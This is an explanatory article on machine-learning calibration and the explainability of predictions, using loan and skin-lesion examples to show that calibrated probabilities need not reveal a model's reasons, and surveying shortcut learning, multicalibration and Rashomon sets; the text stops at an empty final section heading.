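# Model calibration and the explainability of predictions

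## What do "calibrated" and "explained" mean?

Machine-learning models that sort cases into classes usually attach a probability to each prediction. A model is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs, an idea that comes from weather forecasting. An explanation of a prediction describes what led the model to make it. Explaining predictions became its own research field once the most accurate models had grown too complicated for people to interpret directly.

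A bank's model estimates that an applicant has a 0.6 chance of repaying a loan, and the bank refuses because it lends only above 0.7. The applicant can reasonably ask whether about six in ten people with that score repay. Anyone with records of past loans could check this without looking inside the model. The applicant can also ask why the estimate is 0.6, and whether income or existing debt lowered it. A complete list of the reasons for the estimate would answer that, but it wouldn't show whether 0.6 is close to the right figure.

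Some researchers have hoped that good calibration also helps explain predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) wrote in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that calibrated confidence matters for interpretability because people have a natural feel for probabilities, and because a good estimate helps a user judge whether to trust a hard-to-read model. This argument is about when to believe a prediction and doesn't cover why the model made it.

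### Calibration and how to measure it

Write f(x) for the probability that a model gives to an outcome in a case with features x (the facts that the model takes in, such as income). Write Y for what happens: 1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if it doesn't. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p have the outcome. This condition fixes the average outcome within each level set (all the cases that get the same probability) but allows the cases inside to differ, so no single forecast can confirm or refute calibration. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote the UK Met Office on this point. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, but over many days with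 that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

With more than two classes, calibration can be checked in different ways. Guo and colleagues look only at the class the model ranks first, so 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and warn that it is much weaker than requiring the whole list of class probabilities to be right.

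Exact probabilities rarely repeat, so in practice people sort predictions into bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency. The survey reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck did this for 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so forecasts in that range were slightly too low. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

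The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between the two columns, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average probability|.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases, of which 10 have the outcome.

| Probability given | Cases | Average probability | Observed frequency | Gap |
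|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 0.08 |
| above 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.08 |
| above 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.24 |
| above 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.48 |
| above 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum is (11 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.24 + 7 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.05) ÷ 30, or about 0.19. More than half of it comes from the fourth bin, where the model's average prediction was 0.77 but the outcome occurred in two of seven cases.

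ECE depends on the bins as well as on the model. If all 30 cases go into a single bin, the average probability is 0.42 and the observed frequency is 0.33. The ECE falls to 0.09, although no prediction has changed, because probabilities that were too low now cancel others that were too high. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes ECE as a biased estimate of the true calibration error that depends strongly on the number of bins, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that binning can miss some forms of miscalibration. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore deserve some suspicion.

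A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose that 80% of the bank's borrowers repay, and the bank replaces its model with a rule that gives every applicant 0.8. Exactly 80% of them repay, so this base-rate forecaster is calibrated and its ECE is zero. But it is useless for deciding whom to lend to, because every applicant gets the same number. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) argues more generally that binned measures can give good scores to a model that has collapsed to the average of its dataset.

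Conversely, a model can be accurate but badly calibrated. *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability* (Torabian and Urner, 2024) describes a predictor that gives slightly more than 0.5 to every case with the outcome and slightly less than 0.5 to every case without it. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies every case correctly, but it is badly calibrated because the cases it puts just above 0.5 always have the outcome. Accuracy and calibration are independent properties, so each needs a separate check.

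For this reason Silva Filho and colleagues advise reporting ECE alongside a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster gives the true probabilities. The Brier score is one such rule. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The base-rate forecaster at the bank scores 0.16. A second model might give 0.95 to half of the applicants and 0.65 to the other half, and be calibrated at both values. Its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be about 0.14, because it separates better risks from worse ones. An ideal model would give each applicant the true conditional probability, written η(x), which is the probability of the outcome given everything in the input. That model would be calibrated, but the two forecasters at the bank are also calibrated, and their probabilities differ for every applicant.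 Calibration alone therefore can't show that a model gives η(x).

### Recalibration

Neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple computations, are often overconfident. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 classes and measured an ECE of 16.5%. A much older and smaller network had an ECE of 4.9% on the same images but was less accurate. The common remedy is recalibration, which fits a function on held-out data to adjust the model's output probabilities without changing its internals.

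Platt scaling adjusts a model's probabilities with a slope a and a shift b. It takes the logit z, the unbounded score that the model computes before converting it into a probability, and returns σ(az + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The method fits a and b to held-out data. Fitting two parameters takes little data, but they can only correct errors that have roughly this shape.

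Temperature scaling is an even simpler method that divides all logits by one fitted number, T. In a two-class model, a logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. With T = 2, the logit becomes 1 and the probability 0.73. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that overconfident networks typically get a T above 1. This makes their predicted probabilities less extreme. Dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

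Isotonic regression drops the assumption about shape and requires only that a higher score never get a lower probability. It sorts the held-out cases by score and, wherever the observed frequency falls as the score rises, merges neighbours until the fall disappears. The result is a stepped curve that can follow almost any rising curve if there is enough data, but it gives the same probability to cases that the original model scored differently. Venn-Abers prediction builds on isotonic regression and returns a pair of probabilities instead of one.

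### Kinds of explanation

Most methods for explaining predictions are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model is trained. Many return an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which computes attributions by perturbing the input. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output on each. Then it fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original and keeping only a few features. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In one of the paper's tests, a classifier distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier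 relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Neither accuracy nor calibration error measured on the same collection could have exposed this.

Shapley values also come from hiding features, but they share out the credit by a rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to models under the name SHAP. The starting point is the model's average prediction. One then reveals the features of the case one at a time, and notes how far each moves the expected output. The order matters, so a feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders. Suppose the bank's average prediction is 0.80. Knowing only the applicant's income lowers it to 0.70, knowing only the debt lowers it to 0.75,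 and knowing both gives 0.60. Income moves the prediction by −0.10 if it comes first and by −0.15 if it comes second, so its value is −0.125. Debt gets −0.075 by the same reckoning. Together they account for the whole distance from 0.80 to 0.60. With M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution satisfies three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more.

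Gradient methods use calculus to measure how much the predicted class's score would change if each input changed slightly. For images, this gives a saliency map, a picture in which pixels with larger gradients are brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes one with a single backward pass through the network. Raw maps tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Grad-CAM, a popular variant, therefore uses a late layer of the network to produce a coarser heat map of the regions that support the class.

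A counterfactual explanation describes a change, ideally the smallest possible, that would have led to a different result. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000. Wachter and colleagues stress that such an explanation describes how the decision depends on external facts without revealing the model's internal logic. They consider this an advantage, since an applicant mainly needs something to act on or contest. However, there are usually several counterfactuals, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that the useful one is the change the applicant would find easiest to make. Paying off debt may be easier for one person and finding a better job for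 another, and the bank doesn't know which.

The same paper argues that important decisions should rely on models that are interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree or a points table, rather than on post-hoc explanation. Lundberg and Lee agree that, for a simple model, the best explanation is the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing. Their example is attention, a component of language models. Many researchers had read its weights as an explanation until later work cast doubt on that reading.

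### Faithfulness, understanding and reliance

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning. So better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful, and neither is a reader's impression that it makes sense.

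Testing faithfulness directly is harder. A common test erases the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. There are other tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that each relies on its own assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a case close to the loan example, in which researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo developed a procedure for choosing the reasons a lender gives when it refuses credit. An evaluator must decide what to compare the applicant with and how to combine the results. The paper argues that those choices need a justification, which may come from disclosure rules or from the purpose of the disclosure. Faithfulness therefore has no single agreed measure,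 and the reliability of a result about it depends on the test used.

The usual test of whether an explanation helps a person understand a model is simulatability, which is how well the person can predict the model's output on new cases. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, and predict the output for an altered input. Comparing their accuracy with and without explanations measures how much the explanations help. LIME helped in both versions on tabular data. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation. Some recent studies replace the human subjects with language models, which is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026)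 finds that these simulators can predict the output without relying on the explanation, in which case a good score is little evidence of the explanation's quality.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the model where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation of a model that is right nine times in ten will make mostly good decisions, but still over-relies on the model by accepting its wrong recommendations too. A person could in principle rely on a model appropriately without knowing how it works, given a dependable signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

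Many papers also use "calibrated" in a different sense, in the phrase "calibrated trust", to describe a person whose trust fits what the system can do. Research on trust in automation, which *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) discusses, uses the word this way. The method in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) predicts how far a person is about to rely on an AI and uses the prediction to choose when to show a cue. The cue is meant to adjust the person's behaviour, and the AI's probabilities can stay the same. Both senses are relevant to a 2006 experiment that the paper cites, in which McGuirl and Sarter found that showing a system's confidence as it changed could improve people's trust calibration compared with reporting only its overall reliability.

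## What does a calibrated probability say about a case, and what does it hide about the model's reasons?

Two models can be equally well calibrated and reach their probabilities in completely different ways. Suppose a skin clinic photographs lesions, half of which turn out to be malignant. One useful feature is whether the lesion is asymmetric, a medical warning sign. Another is whether the photo includes a ruler, since doctors at this clinic mostly measure lesions that already worry them. Each feature is present in 80% of malignant cases and 20% of benign ones. The features are independent given the outcome, so within each group a ruler is equally common in photos of asymmetric and symmetric lesions.

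Model f uses only the lesion's asymmetry. It gives asymmetric lesions a 0.8 probability of malignancy and all others 0.2. Model g uses only whether the photo contains a ruler, and gives 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't. The numbers for 1,000 lesions are as follows.

| Asymmetric | Ruler | Lesions | Malignant | True rate | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 340 | 320 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
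| yes | no | 160 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| no | yes | 160 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| no | no | 340 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both f and g give 0.8 to 500 lesions, of which 400 are malignant, and 0.2 to the other 500, of which 100 are malignant. Both models are therefore perfectly calibrated, and with a cut-off at 0.5, both classify 80% of the lesions correctly. Yet they classify 320 of the 1,000 lesions differently. Their reliability diagrams, calibration errors and Brier scores are identical, as is any other measure that uses only each model's probabilities and the outcomes.

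### Which other cases got the same probability?

The model f gives 0.8 to a patient whose asymmetric lesion was photographed without a ruler. Calibration guarantees that 80% of the lesions in that level set are malignant, but the patient can only make sense of this by knowing which lesions are in the set. For f, the set contains all the asymmetric lesions. For g, the set that gets 0.8 contains all the lesions photographed with a ruler, and anyone who learned this would immediately see that g relies on the ruler instead of the lesion. For models this simple, describing the level set amounts to explaining the prediction.

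For a neural network that takes in raw pixels, nobody can describe the set of all photos that would get a probability of 0.8. Torabian and Urner conclude that for most complex models the calibration guarantee is meaningless to a human user. That conclusion seems too strong for someone who deals with many cases at once. If a calibrated model gives 100 lesions a 0.8 probability of being malignant, a hospital planning its operations can expect about 80 of them to be malignant, whoever the patients are. The objection is much stronger for a single patient, who wants to know how the number relates to their own lesion.

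Torabian and Urner set out five properties that people often want, or assume they are getting, when they ask for a calibrated model:

1. The model is calibrated.
2. Some cut-off turns its probabilities into the most accurate classifier possible.
3. Its probability equals η(x), the true conditional probability, for every case.
4. Its level sets mean something to a person, and there are few of them.
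5. It is monotonic in η, so a case with a higher true probability never gets a lower number than a case with a lower one. It is strictly monotonic if, in addition, cases with different true probabilities never share a number.

The fifth property reflects the way people compare predictions. Calibration alone doesn't justify concluding that an outcome given 0.89 in one case is more likely than an outcome given 0.57 in another. Someone who sees both figures will probably conclude this anyway, even if they don't know what to make of either one.

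Both f and g have the first, second and fourth properties. They have the second in full, because even a model that used both features would classify only 80% of the lesions correctly. It would be more certain about lesions with both features or neither, but could do no better than guessing on the rest. Torabian and Urner prove that a model other than η can be calibrated and have the best possible accuracy whenever η takes at least two different values on the same side of the cut-off. Such a model can give the groups with those two values their average instead. In the clinic, giving 0.73 to every lesion with at least one of the features and 0.06 to the others would be calibrated and as accurate as using η.

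Both f and g lack the third property and the strict form of the fifth, and these are connected. Torabian and Urner's main theorem is that a model equals η exactly when it is calibrated and strictly monotonic in η. One direction is immediate, because η itself is calibrated and strictly monotonic. For the other, suppose a strictly monotonic model gives some case x a probability different from η(x). Under strict monotonicity, cases with different true probabilities can't be given the same probability, so every case that shares x's predicted probability has the true probability η(x). Among these cases, the outcome occurs with frequency η(x), which differs from the probability the model gave, so the model isn't calibrated.

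In the example, strict monotonicity fails because f gives 0.8 both to lesions with a true rate of 0.94 and to lesions with a true rate of 0.5. The theorem doesn't provide a practical test, because checking strict monotonicity requires knowing how η orders the cases, and the model is needed because η is unknown.

Improving calibration can even make a model rank cases less accurately. Torabian and Urner consider a model that gives one score to a group of four cases and a higher score to another four. The true probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 in the lower-scored group, and all 0.2 in the higher-scored group. The model orders 12 of the 16 pairs across the two groups correctly. Replacing each group's score with its average true probability, 0.325 for the lower group and 0.2 for the higher one, makes the model perfectly calibrated and can't increase its squared error. But it also reverses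 the order of the groups, so only 4 of the 16 pairs are ordered correctly. Isotonic regression can't cause this reversal, since it never gives a higher score a lower probability, but it may merge the two groups.

Merging level sets makes a model easier to read because fewer remain. Torabian and Urner show that merging two level sets and giving both their average score never increases the calibration error, although it can reduce accuracy. Merging all the level sets of a calibrated model produces the base-rate forecaster, which is as easy to read as a model can be but gives every patient a probability of 0.5.

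### The reference-class problem

The patient whose asymmetric lesion was photographed without a ruler belongs to several groups. Asymmetric lesions are malignant 80% of the time, lesions photographed without a ruler 20% of the time, and lesions with both features 50% of the time. All three figures are correct, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

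In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that someone named Sam will die within a year. Statistics can supply a death rate for people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the rate depends on which characteristics are listed, and any list omits facts about Sam that might matter. Adding characteristics doesn't settle the question, because the group shrinks each time until Sam is its only member, and there is no evidence that the rate approaches a stable value along the way.

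Dawid then reverses the approach, starting from a forecaster's individual probabilities and asking which frequencies they would have to match. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always gives the base rate of 50% is calibrated. But if the rain always falls on odd-numbered days, checking those days alone shows that the forecasts are uninformative. The strictest version of this check covers every subset of days that one could select using the forecaster's information. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass this check, their probabilities must converge in the long run.

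This comes close to giving each case a probability of its own, but Dawid points out several limits. The convergence is only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the figure for any one day and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass the check whatever the weather turns out to be. The probabilities also depend on the information available. The right figure for the patient is 0.8 for someone who knows only whether the lesion is asymmetric, and 0.5 for someone who also knows about the ruler. The better-informed figures, 0.94 and 0.5, average 0.8 across all asymmetric lesions, so the two people don't contradict each other. Dawid writes that "there are no such things" as "objective" individual risks against which one might judge both figures.

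Dawid advises using the most detailed information that still allows reliable forecasts, and sometimes deliberately using less. For instance, a court assessing prisoners for parole might consider only a few characteristics set by statute, which would make its estimates less sharp but more robust. Choosing to ignore the ruler at the skin clinic would be a similar decision. We can't use calibration to choose between f and g, because each is calibrated for the information it uses.

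The same problem affects a common argument about fairness. Many writers hold that if a risk score is calibrated within each racial group, a given score means the same thing whatever the person's race. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person also belongs to many other groups, that the score will be miscalibrated within some of them, and that the argument gives no reason to favor racial groups. According to Hu, only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because the cases any other predictor gets wrong can be treated as a group. This claim relies on defining groups by the outcome. If groups may depend only on the input, a model equal to η would be calibrated within all of them, but f and g would still be miscalibrated within many.

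### Grouping loss

It is possible to measure how much the true probabilities vary among cases that get the same number. Write c(x) for the observed frequency in the level set of x, so that a calibrated model has f(x) = c(x). The Brier score then splits into three parts, with E standing for the average over all cases:

Brier score = E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)].

The first term is the error due to miscalibration. The second is the grouping loss, the variation of the true probabilities within level sets. The third is the error that remains even for a model that gives η, because outcomes are uncertain.

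For f, the first term is zero. In its 0.8 group, 68% of the lesions come with a ruler and have a true rate of 0.94, while the other 32% have no ruler and a true rate of 0.5. The grouping loss there is 0.68 × 0.14² + 0.32 × 0.30² ≈ 0.042, and by symmetry it is the same in the 0.2 group. The Brier score of 0.16 is therefore the sum of 0.042 in grouping loss and 0.118 in uncertainty that no model could remove using these two features. The figures for g are identical. Grouping loss is a measure of how much information is missing from a model's probabilities, and we can't use it to identify the information the model used.

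Grouping loss is hard to measure because η is unknown. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) presents a way to estimate a lower bound. The method uses a decision tree fitted on one part of the data to divide each bin of similar probabilities into regions, then compares how often the outcome occurs in those regions on another part. If a model gives 0.7 throughout a bin but the outcome occurs 60% of the time in one region and 80% in the other, the difference reveals grouping loss. The method corrects for chance differences between small regions and for small differences among the model's probabilities within a bin, both of which would inflate the estimate.

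They tried this on 15 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on a test set where the same kinds of object appear as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. Recalibrating with isotonic regression did not change it. After recalibration, the probabilities from one network, ConvNeXt, matched the observed frequencies overall, but the network was strongly overconfident in one part of the input space and underconfident in another. It also had more grouping loss than ViT, which was only slightly more accurate. Judging from the images, the parts seemed to differ in how realistic the pictures were.

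On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss on topics absent from its training, but no evidence of it on familiar ones. The method gives only a lower bound, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the true probabilities are uniform within a level set. Still, the results suggest that the gap between a calibrated probability and η is widest on unfamiliar inputs, where a user may most want to know how far to trust the probability.

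Recalibration can't distinguish between cases with the same predicted probability, because it adjusts only that number. If f gives two lesions the same 0.8, any function of that number will give them the same result, so separating them requires information from the input.

### Calibrated for the wrong reason

Suppose both models move to a new clinic where the kinds of lesion are the same but the photos never include a ruler. Nothing changes for f. But g now gives everyone a probability of 0.2, although half of the lesions are malignant, so its calibration error rises from zero to 0.3. No calibration test on photos from the first clinic could have predicted this, because g was perfectly calibrated there. An explanation could have predicted it before the move by testing the effect of erasing the ruler from a photo, which lowers g's probability from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves f's unchanged.

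Researchers call this kind of dependence shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that is correlated with the outcome in the training data but has no stable connection to it. *CAMEO* (2026) names rulers and the tone of the surrounding healthy skin among the shortcuts that recur in collections of skin images. It notes that balanced tests on data like the training data don't reveal these shortcuts, which appear later as gaps in performance between skin tones, devices and clinics.

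The link between rulers and cancer is weaker in real data than in the example. In the images that *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) examined, 29% of malignant cases and 21% of benign ones had ruler marks. Earlier research had associated rulers with benign lesions, so the direction of the shortcut may differ between collections. Black frames around the picture were a stronger cue, present in about 26% of malignant and 5% of benign cases. When the researchers inserted a frame into test images, the prediction switched from benign to malignant for almost all of them.

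Chest X-rays offer a more worrying case. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) took 93,203 images from the Spanish collection PadChest and blanked out either the lungs or everything else. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with a condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For all five conditions they tested, including pneumonia, networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. Networks could still reach an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia when the whole rectangle enclosing the lungs was removed from both training and test images.

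Part of this result may have a legitimate explanation, since signs of some conditions extend beyond the lungs and cutting along the lung outline may destroy details at the edge. The patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray can't account for the result alone, because a simple model given only those facts reached an AUC of just 0.60 for pneumonia. The same test on photographs of the retina was more reassuring, because blanking out the optic disc, the part doctors examine for glaucoma, lowered the AUC to 0.58.

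Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, looked for shortcuts by changing the images instead of covering parts of them. Their image generator adds one abnormality, such as a lung mass, to a real chest X-ray and is designed to keep everything else the same. In every diagnostic model they tested, adding one finding changed the predictions for other findings. For example, adding fluid in the lungs might change the prediction for a hernia. Even in Ark+, the model that relied least on such shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the images' rankings for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

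The edits didn't always add only the intended condition. Radiologists found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to gain only fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50% of those meant to gain only one of the other conditions. Part of the increase in heart-related predictions may therefore have been correct. But training a model on a mixture of real and edited images largely removed the effect. It also raised the model's AUC by 3 to 19% on held-out images from the same source and from another collection, which supports the view that the original dependence was at least partly spurious.

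### Checking calibration within subgroups

Checking calibration separately for different kinds of case reveals more about a model. When the 1,000 lesions are split by asymmetry, f remains calibrated in both halves, but g does not. Among asymmetric lesions, 94% of those to which g gives 0.8 are malignant, as are 50% of those to which it gives 0.2. Asymmetry therefore contains information about malignancy that g does not use.

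Comparing photos with and without a ruler gives the opposite result, and g passes while f fails. Among the lesions to which f gives 0.8, 94% are malignant if there is a ruler and 50% if there isn't. So subgroup checks can expose useful information that a model leaves out, but they don't detect its dependence on a feature it should ignore. A hospital that used the ruler check to look for shortcuts would wrongly approve g, which relies on the ruler.

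Multicalibration extends the subgroup check to a large collection of groups at once. It requires that for every group G in the collection and every probability p,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in G) = p.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to choose which patients get a follow-up visit. If the score is multicalibrated, the bad outcome occurs in about 30% of the patients who score 0.3 within each chosen group, such as patients of a certain age or with a certain history.

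An algorithm can build such a model by repeated correction. It finds a group and a predicted probability that differs from the observed frequency, moves the predictions for those cases to the observed frequency, and looks for another mismatch. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process must end. If the algorithm starts from g and uses the two asymmetry groups, four corrections change the probabilities to 0.94, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.06, so multicalibration recovers η exactly in this small example.

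In general it doesn't, because the collection of groups is much coarser than the full input. Multicalibration also takes more data than ordinary calibration, which needs about 1/ε² cases for an error of at most ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration needs roughly 1/ε³ when the number of groups grows with the required precision. Halving the permitted error then takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. For a fixed number of groups, the rate is still 1/ε². According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, estimating how far an existing model is from being multicalibrated can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one from scratch.

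Multicalibration is also limited by the choice of groups. Checking calibration with and without a ruler requires a record of which photos contain one, and requiring f to pass that check forces it to use the ruler. This correction would improve its Brier score at the first clinic from 0.16 to 0.118. But at the clinic without rulers, the corrected model would give a probability of 0.5 to asymmetric lesions, 80% of which are malignant, and 0.06 to the others, 20% of which are malignant. Its calibration error there would be 0.22, compared with zero for the original f. Multicalibration rewards the use of any predictive information in the groups, including shortcuts, so choosing the groups involves the same judgement as choosing what information a forecast should use.

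### Equally good models with different reasons

f and g give the same probability for 680 of the 1,000 lesions, but for different reasons. For example, both give 0.8 for an asymmetric lesion photographed with a ruler. A faithful counterfactual explanation for f would be that it would have given 0.2 if the lesion had been symmetric, while one for g would be that it would have given 0.2 if the photo had not included a ruler.

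For many problems, a large number of models perform about equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of this set, since another training run could have produced an equally good model that works differently. The paper cites work by Brunet and colleagues from 2022 in which models with almost the same accuracy gave the same features attributions of opposite sign, so a fact that counted for the outcome in one model counted against it in another.

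Such differences can arise even between models of the same type trained on the same data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared image classifiers that predicted the same class for the same picture, and measured how many of the most important features their attributions shared. Models that differed only in their random starting values often had markedly different attributions. Including slightly less accurate models had little effect on the level of disagreement.

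*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studied pairs of models with equivalent predictions and counted their explanations as substantially different if the rank correlation between their attributions was below 0.5. It calls the result an "Explanation Lottery" because a practitioner has to pick one explanation of a decision without a principled reason to prefer it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) takes a more favourable view of such differences, arguing that models that work differently should have different explanations and that this can help people choose between models whose outputs look the same.

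The lesion example supports the second view, since there are good grounds for preferring f. It relies on asymmetry, which is a property of the lesion, while the ruler reflects only the habits of one clinic. But this preference comes from medical knowledge, which neither the explanations nor the calibration figures contain. If the two features were equally sensible blood tests, the explanations would still differ, but there would be no comparable reason to choose between them, and the word "lottery" would be fair.

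*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) argues that data can resolve substantial disagreements between two models' probabilities. The method collects the cases where one model gives a much higher probability than the other and measures how often the outcome occurs in that group. Since the models predict different averages for the group, at least one of them must differ from the measured rate. The method adjusts that model's predictions to match the rate, which reduces its squared error, and repeats the process until the two models agree on almost all cases.

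In the example, the first such group is the 160 asymmetric lesions without a ruler. There f gives 0.8 and g gives 0.2, but half are malignant, so both are wrong and move to 0.5. The same happens for the 160 symmetric lesions with a ruler. Now the models agree on every case and the Brier score has fallen from 0.16 to 0.131. Both are still wrong on the other lesions, giving 0.8 where the true rate is 0.94 and 0.2 where it is 0.06. Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees agreement but not truth. In this case ordinary recalibration would correct the remaining errors, since the level sets no longer mix lesions with different true rates.

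According to Roth and colleagues, equally good models with conflicting probabilities persist only because researchers restrict themselves to a particular type of model. Here, f and g are each limited to one feature, and the reconciled model uses both. This is a convincing answer to disagreement about probabilities, at least where there is enough data, but not to disagreement about reasons. The method corrects nothing for the 680 lesions on which f and g agreed from the start, although the two models' reasons have nothing in common. The reconciled model also depends on the ruler, as g did, and the clinic might have preferred to drop that dependence.

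A person turned down because of a score is usually dealing with one particular model, and European law now entitles them to know how it used their data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that let her understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to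 a counterfactual explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that a company claiming trade secrets must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Proof that the score was calibrated would not meet this standard, because it would not tell her which of her data had counted against her.

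## Do calibrated probabilities help people understand a model, or only decide when to rely on it?

Experiments show fairly clearly that when people can see how confident a model is in each prediction, they follow it more often when it is confident. There is less evidence that their decisions improve as a result, and almost none on whether calibrated probabilities help them understand how the model works.

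Relying on a model selectively does not always lead to more correct decisions, and neither outcome requires understanding the model. Suppose a loan officer has a model's predictions for 100 applicants. The model is right on 90% of the 50 cases where its confidence is high and on 60% of the 50 where its confidence is low, for a total of 75. The officer follows it on the first 50 and decides the rest alone. If the officer is right on 70% of those, 80 decisions are correct. If the officer is right on only 60%, the total is 75, the same as following the model every time. The officer doesn't need to know which information the model uses in either case. To test understanding, a researcher would ask the officer to predict the model's output for other applicants.

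### Showing people a calibrated confidence

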